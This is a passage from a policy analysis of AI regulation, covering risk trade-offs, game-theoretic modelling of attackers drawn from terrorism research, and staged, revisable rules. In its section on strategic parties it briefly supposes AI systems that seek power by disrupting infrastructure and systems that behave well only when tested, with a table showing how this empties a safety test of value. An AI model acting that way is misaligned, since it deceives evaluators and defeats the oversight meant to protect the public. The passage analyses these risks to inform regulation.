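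Graham and Wiener were the only advocates of the method who had considered accidental benefits, and they expected them to be rarer than accidental harms. They argued that the people a rule harms by accident often have no say when officials write it, so nobody prevents the harm, and that no comparable process produces accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz see no reason to expect a rule's unplanned effects to be mostly bad, and they give examples of accidental benefits from medicine, air pollution and wetlands.

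Lofstedt and Schlag find some truth in the charge but think it unfair to the whole field, since Wiener and others have repeatedly asked for both kinds of effect. They add that regulators have their own bias. In a 2013 bill on chemicals, the Swedish government described the health benefits and suggested that the rules might even help companies, but didn't discuss substitute risks. That is only one bill, but it shows why an outside analyst might concentrate on the harms. It makes sense to correct both biases by including the missing effects, which the formula for net risk reduction already allows for.

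The AI table has three rows for countervailing risks and none for co-benefits. Outside testers who look for dangerous abilities would probably also find ordinary security flaws, and stronger protection against model theft would also protect users' data. If these benefits were worth $400 million a year, the billion-dollar testing rule would have to prevent 60 expected deaths a year to break even instead of 100.

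*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie 2025) finds the opposite omission in European law. The AI Act sorts systems by risk but has no way of assessing what society gains from them. The Commission's impact assessment listed six problems for the law to solve. Only one was the failure to use AI for the benefit of society, and the Commission treated that mainly as a question of Europe's competitiveness. An assessment could thus leave out the benefits of an AI system, the co-benefits of the rule that restricts it, or both.

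### Rights and absolute limits

Some critics would replace part of the comparison with limits that no benefit can override. The AI Act has several. It bans social scoring, for example, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. A regulator doesn't have to show that a particular social-scoring system does more harm than good. The Act's limit on live facial recognition in public is less absolute, and somebody still has to weigh the harms case by case. Police may use the technology to find missing people or to prevent a terrorist attack, but normally only after a court or an independent authority has decided that the particular use is necessary and proportionate.

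The ban on social scoring needs no such weighing because a government or company can simply refrain from the practice, but nobody can avoid all risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the precautionary principle are difficult to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Suppose, for example, that a government forbids every project with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. It must then reject a project with a 1-in-9,000 chance, even one that would cure most cancers. Yet it can approve 100 projects with a 1-in-20,000 chance each, which together carry a risk of about 1 in 200. It could cap the total risk instead, but then somebody would have to make trade-offs in deciding which projects deserve a share of it.

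Absolute limits suit the danger of concentrated power better than the danger of extinction. A law can forbid a licensed developer from using its models against the government's political opponents, and a court can determine whether it did. A law forbidding developers from risking human extinction would either stop all work on advanced AI or depend on an estimate of the risk.

### Deliberation

Budish and Fourie would rely more on discussion among the people affected. Fourie's framework has one stage in which participants agree on rules and procedures, another in which they argue about what an AI system would mean for society, and another in which officials decide and answer for the decision. He wants participants to ask what the system would enable people to do as well as what harm it might cause.

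Deliberation can show how much risk the people affected would accept, which analysts may not know. In the 1980s, HIV activists persuaded drug regulators to give them access to experimental medicines. The patients would bear the risk and receive the benefit, and they knew better than the regulators how much danger they would accept. AI cases are rarely this simple, because people in other countries and people not yet born would also bear the risk, and they can't take part in a national consultation. Deliberation also can't supply a missing probability.

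Borsuk and colleagues see no conflict, because participants need an analysis to learn who might be affected. They argue that without one, an open process may favour the loudest voices. They also say that risk-risk analysis imposes no single measure and no rule for deciding. That is a fair answer to critics who think the method turns everything into deaths or dollars, but without a common measure, analysts can't determine whether to license a single developer. They can only describe the harms and rule out worse options. Deliberation is most useful for choices like this, where the facts leave more than one reasonable answer and people will want to know who decided and why.

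### Does every decision imply an exchange rate?

Defenders of the method reply to all these critics that, as Esty puts it, "there is no escaping risk analysis". Even an official who refuses to weigh an AI restriction trades one risk for another, and an observer can work out the relative weights that the decision implies. Given the figures in the table, a government that licenses a single developer acts as though extinction were at least 20 times as bad as lasting control by a few people.

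The observer learns less than this suggests, since one decision gives only a lower limit. "At least 20" is compatible with 21 and with a million. The figure also assumes that the government believed those probabilities and decided by weighing them. A court that refuses to jail an innocent man, even to prevent a riot, is refusing to trade his liberty at all, so its decision doesn't imply a rate of exchange between his liberty and the riot's damage. And an implied rate may be a bad one. If one agency spends $1 million to save a life and another spends $100 million, their decisions imply different values of life, and nobody can tell from the decisions alone which is right.

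The reply does prove something about consistency. Suppose the government that licensed a single developer had rejected another rule, which would have lowered the chance of extinction by 2 points and raised the chance of lasting control by 10. The rule it chose lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 point and raises the chance of lasting control by 20. The rejected rule would have left both dangers smaller, so it was better on these two measures however they are weighed against each other. Critics who reject a common scale still have reason to care about this mistake, and an analyst can find it only by writing down both sets of figures. The government might defend its choice on other grounds, for example that the rejected rule would have violated rights, but it would then have to state those grounds.

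Agencies that regulate air pollutants or road safety make enough decisions for outsiders to check them against each other in this way. Governments have made few decisions about advanced AI, and experts dispute the probabilities the check would require.

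## The view that adversaries must be modelled as players

Even if experts agreed on the chance that someone will use an AI model in an attack, a new safety rule could make their estimate wrong, because people planning attacks would respond to the rule. Terrorism researchers have argued about this problem since the September 2001 attacks. The US government was estimating terrorism risk with methods engineers had developed for accidents, and critics objected that an attack is a choice, which the attacker can make after studying the defences.

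### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After 2001 the US government combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the national laboratories offered it a technique from nuclear safety called probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the chains of events that could lead to a disaster and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. For terrorism, DHS often used a shorter version:

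risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone attacks a bridge this year, an even chance that the attack succeeds, and 400 people would die, the risk is the product of the three, or 2 expected deaths a year. An official can rank thousands of sites this way and spend money on the ones at the top. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the same formula to organise the dangers of AI.

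The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, an early critic, questioned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) whether such formulas can tell officials where to spend money. One of his objections is that the factors may depend on each other. Suppose guards are absent from a port a tenth of the time, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone tries to attack it this year. Multiplying gives a 1 in 100 chance of a successful attack. But if the attackers watch the port and strike when the guards are away, the chance is 1 in 10. At a second port, guards are absent a fifth of the time, the chance of an attempt is 1 in 5, and the attackers don't watch, so the chance of success is 1 in 25. Multiplying makes the second port look four times as dangerous as the first, when the first is two and a half times as dangerous as the second.

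An analyst could avoid this mistake by estimating vulnerability at the moment of attack. She would then need to know how attackers choose their moment, which the formula doesn't include. A patient attacker waits for a better opportunity than an impatient one, so the same port is more vulnerable to him.

### Two targets and one guard

A defender has two sites, A and B, and can protect only one at a time. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm at A and 80 at B. An attack always succeeds at an unprotected site and has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at a protected one. In the past, 70 per cent of attacks were on A and 30 per cent were on B.

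The formula gives a risk of 0.7 × 1 × 100 = 70 at A and 0.3 × 1 × 80 = 24 at B. She protects A and expects to lose 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 per attack. But an attacker who sees the protection at A expects to do only 20 in damage there and 80 at B, so he attacks B. She loses 80, more than twice what she predicted. If she moves the protection to B, he attacks A and she loses 100.

She does better by being unpredictable. If she protects A with probability *p* and B the rest of the time, the expected loss is 100 − 80*p* from an attack on A and 16 + 64*p* from an attack on B. The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected loss. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, so her best choice makes them equal, which happens when *p* is about 0.58. Her expected loss is then about 53.

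| Protection | Loss if attacks follow the past pattern | Loss if the attacker studies the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 38 | 80 |
| Always B | 75 | 100 |
| A with probability 0.58, otherwise B | 53 | 53 |

The defender can announce the odds, but she has to keep each day's choice secret. If the attacker could see which site was protected, he would always strike the other one, and she would lose 88 on average. Unannounced inspections of AI developers could work this way, but a filter on a public chatbot couldn't, because anyone can test it before deciding what to do.

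### What the attacker can find out

Experts can also make their probabilities wrong by publishing them. Suppose they rank five kinds of attack from most to least likely. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that an attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, because the government will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He would then pick the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely would not happen. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, might copy whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then come true even if they had drawn it up at random.

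Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, two plans could each kill a million people. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. The government can defend heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000. Since B is more likely to work, the obvious choice is to defend heavily against B. The table gives the expected deaths, which depend on what the attacker can learn before he acts.

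| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, there is a 40 per cent chance that the attacker discovers that B will fail, in which case he tries A, which the government has left undefended. The plans and the government's own estimates are the same in all three rows. If the government doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities that fits the facts and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. This is the maximin rule again, applied to a range of probabilities, and here it favours the light defence. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, that choice leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths.

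In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans sometimes learns that neither will work and gives up, so the chance of an attack falls to 72 per cent. But all of those attacks succeed, whereas an attacker who can't do research succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Their claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans is therefore true only of the chance of an attack. Better information makes the attacker more dangerous unless the government has defended well. This matters for AI because a capable model could do some of the research for him.

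Past data can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks by elite and ordinary terrorists.

| | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B as with A. But the elite attackers usually chose A, so a government that has only the bottom row will conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed. If the government strengthens its defences against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double.

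In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, applied the same criticism to a real model. DHS had built a computer tool to assess the risk of terrorists releasing each of 28 biological agents, using experts' probabilities for what the terrorists would do. The committee objected that those figures described past events, while a terrorist looks ahead and keeps adjusting his tactics to exploit weaknesses. It wrote that the probability of a terrorist choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the tool until the department had corrected these problems and the tool's mathematical errors.

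One of the alternatives the committee proposed was a three-stage model. The government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks his best response, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. Cox had recommended a similar model with the first two stages.

### Metal detectors and the move to other attacks

The best-known evidence that terrorists respond in this way comes from airports. The United States introduced metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) describes a 1978 study in which the economist William Landes estimated that without the detectors there would have been at least 2.7 more American hijackings a quarter. He concluded that the detectors' benefits far exceeded their cost, but he studied only hijackings.

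Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which each kind could affect the others. After airports around the world installed detectors, hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter. Other hostage-takings rose by about 4 a quarter at first and by just over 5 in the long run. If these were the only effects, the detectors would have prevented more than twice as many incidents as they caused.

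But an updated study found that terrorist incidents with casualties rose by 8.83 a quarter in the short run and 12.38 in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 usually hurt few people, so terrorists seem to have moved to deadlier methods. The detectors clearly reduced the target risk, but estimating their net effect would require the number of victims in each kind of attack.

Gaibulloev and Sandler describe similar responses to other measures. When the United States fortified its embassies, more diplomats died in assassinations outside them. After American planes bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose steeply and then dropped for a while, leaving the average number unchanged, because terrorists had brought forward attacks they were already planning.

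The shift may not always be this large. In a pooled analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, summarised on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, tighter airport security led to about 6.8 more non-hijacking incidents per period. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they do little to confirm one another. All the estimates also depend heavily on one date in early 1973, so other changes around then could have affected them, such as the agreement the United States and Cuba signed that February to return or prosecute hijackers.

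Studies of ordinary crime often find that blocking one kind of offence doesn't lead to another. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) describes such shifts as "far from inevitable" and notes that prevention sometimes reduces crime in places it wasn't aimed at. Gaibulloev and Sandler mention a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan. Terrorism fell for a week in the districts hit and apparently didn't rise in neighbouring ones. Attackers probably switch when they have a close substitute that serves the same purpose. Terrorists who wanted hostages and publicity had several alternatives to hijacking a plane.

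### Three strategic parties in AI

Anyone who applies the threat formula to AI has to decide whose choices to include. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI systems, or the systems themselves as the relevant actors. Three kinds of party could respond to an AI safety rule: misusers, rival developers and states, and AI systems that may behave differently when tested. Each makes a risk in the AI table endogenous.

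**Misusers** want the help that the rule denies them. Suppose site A in the example is the most capable AI model, B is a slightly weaker model that anyone can download, and the defender puts safeguards on A. If she ignores B, she will think that the safeguards reduce the possible damage from 100 to 20. But a determined misuser switches to B and does 80, so the safeguards are worth 20, not 80. Against determined misusers, safeguards are worth only the gap between the restricted model and the best alternative. They lose value as downloadable models catch up, even if they work perfectly. Less determined misusers may give up, so the value of the rule depends heavily on how many misusers are in each group.

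Rival developers and states aren't trying to defeat the rule, and may welcome it because it slows a competitor. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), describes five overlapping races, including those to build artificial general intelligence, spread AI through the economy and gain military power from it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such competition weakens the incentive to slow down.

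Suppose the leading developer could launch a system now with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, or spend a year on testing and cut the chance to 4 per cent. If a less careful rival overtakes it during that year, the rival's launch carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Testing then lowers the overall risk if the rival's chance of taking the lead is below about 55 per cent. That chance depends on how the rival reacts to the delay. It might hire more engineers to exploit the opening, or decide that the danger is real and slow down too. A government can influence this choice, for example by offering to keep a testing rule only as long as the rival's country adopts the same one.

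Governments face a similar problem with terrorism. Gaibulloev and Sandler explain that when one country improves its defences, terrorists may attack a less protected country instead, so countries race to protect themselves and together spend too much. But when one country weakens a terrorist group, every country the group threatens becomes safer, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Similarly, a country that restricts its own AI models may drive misusers to foreign ones. It may also do too little safety research, because other countries share the benefits.

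**AI systems** are the most disputed of the three. Jackson separates scenarios in which people misuse AI from those in which AI systems cause harm intentionally, such as by disrupting infrastructure to get more power for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the line between threat and vulnerability may then blur. Weak oversight is a vulnerability, but it could also allow a system to become a threat, so an analyst can't estimate the two separately and multiply them.

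A testing rule can go wrong if a system behaves differently in tests than in use, whatever the system wants. Suppose one new system in ten is dangerous, safe systems always pass, and the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones.

| Share of dangerous systems that behave well only during tests | Chance that a system is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

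In the last row the test is worthless, but a developer who believes the first row applies may release the system more widely and give it access to more computers than it would an untested one. This false confidence is a countervailing risk of the testing rule. The rule can also increase that risk, because if developers keep adjusting systems until they pass a known test, some of those systems may behave well only under test conditions, and the test would then defeat itself much like the published ranking of attacks.

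### What probabilistic analysis can still do

The analysts who worked with the DHS formula rejected the criticism. Barry Ezell and his colleagues argued in 2010 that a probability judgement about terrorists does not differ fundamentally from one about natural hazards, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the critics' methods would work outside toy examples. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of facts they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, or that a game-theoretic model would do better.

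They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predicted political events slightly less well than random guessing would have. If so, experts would also be poor judges of attackers' aims, which a game-theoretic model needs. Their other example is a Pentagon programme for forecasting conflicts, which could nearly reach its target of 80 per cent accuracy by assuming that current conflicts would continue. A model that assumes this misses the start of every new conflict. Forecasts of AI misuse based on past incidents could fail in the same way.

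A better defence of probabilistic analysis is that many attackers are opportunists who don't study the defences. In the two-site example, if every attacker follows the past pattern, always protecting A is best and the loss really is 38. Always protecting A remains best as long as fewer than about 37 per cent of attackers study the defences. The formula's recommendation can therefore be right even when its forecast is wrong. AI regulators might reasonably use past incidents to plan against ordinary fraud, where most offenders take the easiest route, and use strategic models to plan against the few people capable of a mass attack.

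Game-theoretic models also need information that nobody has. Suppose B is a national symbol and the attacker values it at 120, although losing it would cost the defender only 80. If she protects A 58 per cent of the time and B the rest, her expected loss is 53 whichever site he attacks, so she doesn't have to guess his aims. If she knows how he values B, she can reduce her expected loss to 44 by protecting A only 44 per cent of the time, because he will still attack B. But if she is wrong and he values the sites as she does, he will attack A and her expected loss will be 65.

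That guarantee covers only the sites on her list. If she overlooked a third site worth 90, he can attack it and she loses 90. This gap is more serious for AI, because nobody can list everything a misuser or rival might do with a technology that is still changing.

The two approaches can also be combined. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge. In standard game theory, common knowledge means that each side knows the other's options and aims and knows that the other knows its own. The defender models the attacker's decision as well as she can, assigns probabilities to what she doesn't know about him, and works out how likely he is to choose each target. She then uses those probabilities in an ordinary expected-loss calculation. If she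 thinks the next attacker is equally likely to study the defences or follow the past pattern, always protecting A gives an expected loss of 59 and varying the protection gives 53. The analysis now produces the threat estimate, as the National Research Council wanted, and the defender still compares the risks and chooses the smaller one.

Some measures help whatever the attacker decides. Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more on helping power grids and other systems keep working or recover quickly. Jackson recommends similar resilience against AI incidents. In the two-site example, emergency services that halved the damage anywhere would limit the loss to 50 even if the attacker chose A every time. This is slightly better than varying the protection, and would also halve the loss at the site the defender forgot. Resilience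 is much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves too few people to recover.

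## The view that rules should be staged and revised

A government that doesn't know how dangerous an AI system is, or how misusers will respond to a rule, can still act on its best guess if it commits to checking that guess later. Under adaptive regulation, officials plan from the beginning to review a rule and change it as evidence arrives. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report from IRGC, a Swiss organisation that studies risk, starts from the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with fast-moving technology. One speaker, Arthur Petersen of University College London, closely linked adaptive regulation to deep uncertainty. If nobody can agree on the probabilities today, a rule that stays the same for twenty years relies on today's guess being right.

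### Planned and unplanned revision

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that most rules change only after they fail to prevent a highly visible disaster or their opponents undermine them. Congress changed American drug law after thalidomide, for example. The paper reserves the term planned adaptation for programmes in which the agency commits in advance to re-evaluating its policy from scratch and somebody makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. An agency that scraps old rules without studying their effects doesn't qualify, and neither does one that studies the effects and ignores the results. The US road-safety agency published a series of evaluations of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of anyone using them to adjust a rule.

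Lawmakers have several ways to turn a good intention into a commitment, and they can combine them.

| Device | How it works | In a rule on testing AI models | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The law sets a date for a fresh assessment | Outside scientists check every two years whether the tests still catch dangerous models | The agency misses the date |
| Trigger | A measurable event changes the requirements | A model that reaches a set level of skill at hacking needs stronger protection | Nobody measures the skill, or the level is too high |
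| Data duty | Companies or agencies must collect the evidence a review will need | Developers report serious incidents | Companies report late, or very little |
| Sunset clause | The rule expires unless legislators renew it | The testing requirement ends after five years | Legislators renew it without scrutiny, or let a useful rule lapse |

A sunset clause looks like the strongest of these because the rule ends if legislators do nothing, but they may vote to keep it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

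### The record in other fields

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in American regulation and collected 32 promising initiatives, only five of which met their conditions. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative or that it involved more than minor paperwork. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine old rules, but only Bush's 90-day effort in 1992 left a public account of the results. Murray Weidenbaum, a senior Republican adviser on regulation, later wrote that "it is difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

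Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, attribute part of this slow progress to a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions responsible for it. The goal of a review can be to determine whether a rule is still relevant, how to improve it, or what regulators can learn from it. An agency that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another.

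The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for the main air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard. The agency has often missed its deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, the reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others. The standard for airborne particles, for example, first covered visible black smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles were more strongly associated with illness, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had also increased the agency's research budget, which paid for a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews.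 McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation, so even a slow and contested review of this standard can be very valuable.

In aviation, safety reviews follow accidents instead of a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and sends recommendations to the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The authorities have adopted over 80 per cent of its more than 10,000 recommendations. This method depends on accidents and near misses, so for AI it suits failures that society can survive.

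Drug regulation is the closest parallel to releasing an AI system early and studying it afterwards. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases when an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, suggests that they will help patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm this. Patients get the drugs sooner, but a company has less reason to finish a trial once its drug is on sale. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals. Companies had not completed the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and about a third of those trials were past their planned completion dates. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't complete the withdrawal until 2023. In December 2022 Congress allowed the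 agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

The arrangement for ordinary drug approvals was even weaker. The FDA relied heavily on doctors to report side effects, so a busy doctor had to suspect a treatment she had chosen and take the time to report it. After the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, proposed reviewing every new drug five years after launch. It also wanted the office that approved drugs to make decisions about those on the market jointly with the FDA's safety office.

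In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide on the rule. Outsiders, usually Congress, had to impose planned adaptation on the agencies because no agency had promoted it enthusiastically. For AI, this suggests that neither the developer nor the agency that licensed a model should judge whether the licence was a mistake.

McCray and colleagues also argue that review dates lead to more research. If everyone regards a decision as final, nobody has much reason to pay for a study of whether it was right. Delay has quasi-option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and a scheduled review makes that more likely.

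### Learning as time passes

A plan to revise a rule leaves open how strict it should be at first. Two economic models lead to very different recommendations because they rest on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors that can switch from an old technology to a new one, which is more productive and improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

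gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the damage from the disaster and the output that the old technology would have produced. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors should adopt.

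The next table applies their formula to invented figures. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one starts 20 per cent more productive. There is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck. In a disaster, the yearly damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times a sector's output. People discount the future at 5 per cent a year.

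| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, if the technology improves 3% a year | The same, if it improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 5 | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% | 13% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% | 31% |
| 20 | 3% | 86% | 63% |

The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up. After the first few years, the faster-improving of two technologies should also spread more slowly, which seems counterintuitive. Acemoglu and Lensman explain this partly by assuming that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so the possible harm grows faster too. Faster growth also makes future output count for more, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) qualify both results. The best path "typically" accelerates, and faster growth slows adoption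 if the possible damage is large.

Without regulation, companies may adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If the government can't do that, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough may help. But their model includes only output and damage, and leaves out anyone who dies while waiting for a medicine.

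### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely they use the technology. They assume this mostly for simplicity, but they also think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes instead that people learn about harm only by using the technology.

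His model has two periods. Full use of AI gives a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability that AI is harmful is *μ*, and the second period counts for a fraction *δ* of the first. If AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy uses it in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm before the second is also *x*. Using AI in the first period is therefore the only way to learn whether it is harmful, and full use always reveals this.

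Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 3 and *δ* is 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, full adoption would be worth 1 − 3*μ* in each period, so AI would be worth adopting only if *μ* were below 1/3.

If people can learn and can also stop using AI, full adoption is again worth 1 − 3*μ* in the first period. In the second, people continue only if AI turns out to be safe, which has a probability of 1 − *μ* and is worth 0.9. The total is

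(1 − 3*μ*) + 0.9(1 − *μ*) = 1.9 − 3.9*μ*

This is positive if *μ* is below 0.49. When *μ* is between 0.33 and 0.49, people should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

If adoption is irreversible, any share that adopts in the first period is stuck in the second. Suppose a share *x* adopts now and everyone else follows unless harm appears. The total value is

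(1 − 3*μ*)(*x* + 0.9) + 1.8*μx*(1 − *x*)

The last term is the gain from discovering harm in time. The probability of discovering it is *μx*, the share still free to stay out is 1 − *x*, and each unit that stays out avoids a net loss of 2 in the second period, worth 1.8 today. When nearly everyone else has already adopted, the last few users gain 1 − 3*μ* on average by joining in the first period, but if AI is harmful they also lose 1.8 in the second, which they could have avoided by waiting. They should join only if 1 − 4.8*μ* is positive, so full adoption is best only if *μ* is below 0.21.

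When *μ* is above 0.21, partial adoption is better than full adoption. The best share is ½ + (1 − 3*μ*) ÷ (3.6*μ*), as long as the total value remains positive.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
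| 35% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | None | 100% | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist bolder.

The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper contains some algebraic mistakes. It prints the limit for the reversible case as (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* − *δb*), which would be 0.90 here, but the preceding sum gives (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), or 0.49. At a probability of 0.90, full adoption would lose 1.61 on average. For the irreversible case, the draft implies that some adoption is worthwhile up to 0.42. The correct limit is about 0.375, where the best share drops from 41 per cent to nothing. The draft's formula for partial adoption is also wrong and would give full adoption at 25 per cent. None of these mistakes changes the direction of his results. In the abstract of the published version,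 Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when people can reverse it.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm without public use. If adoption is reversible, tests give no reason to change the pace of first-period adoption. If it is irreversible, they are a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman found. With the same figures and a test that always finds the harm, immediate adoption is best below 0.21 and waiting for the result is best above it.

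Which assumption suits AI depends on the harm. Gans's example is education, where AI may make assessment harder and discourage students but may also give them new ways to learn, and researchers can't learn in a laboratory how schools will adapt. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people can often limit after they appear. By contrast, experts can test before release whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and finding out through use could kill a great many people. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That is fair for harms that only public use can reveal and that people can undo.

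Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm depends on the share of the economy that uses AI, which favours large releases. But a small trial may reveal much more than its size suggests. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, and a trial with a tenth of users would reveal the harm nine times in ten. If adoption is reversible, the trial is worth 0.45 and full adoption only 0.34. If adoption is irreversible, the trial is still worth 0.38, whereas under Gans's assumption any use would lose value on average. This is the best argument for staged release, and it depends on how much early users can reveal.

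### A policy instead of a launch date

Most of Bostrom's models of superintelligence produce a launch date, because they assume that people know how dangerous the system is and how fast the danger is falling. In a later model he drops the first assumption. When the system first becomes available, its chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Safety research then reduces the risk, and researchers test the system each time the remaining risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

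The average risk is 50 per cent at the start. The next table shows what the decision-maker should believe after one and two tests under these assumptions.

| | Without tests | After only passes | After only failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Second test | 32% | 13% | 56% |

Anyone who fixed a launch date at the time of the second test would accept an average risk of 32 per cent, whereas someone who waited for the results could launch after two passes and keep working after two failures. Bostrom therefore looks for the best policy, a rule for whether to launch or continue given each possible set of results. He finds that it usually leads to a short delay, and that launch should typically come within a year or two unless the system's initial risk was very high.

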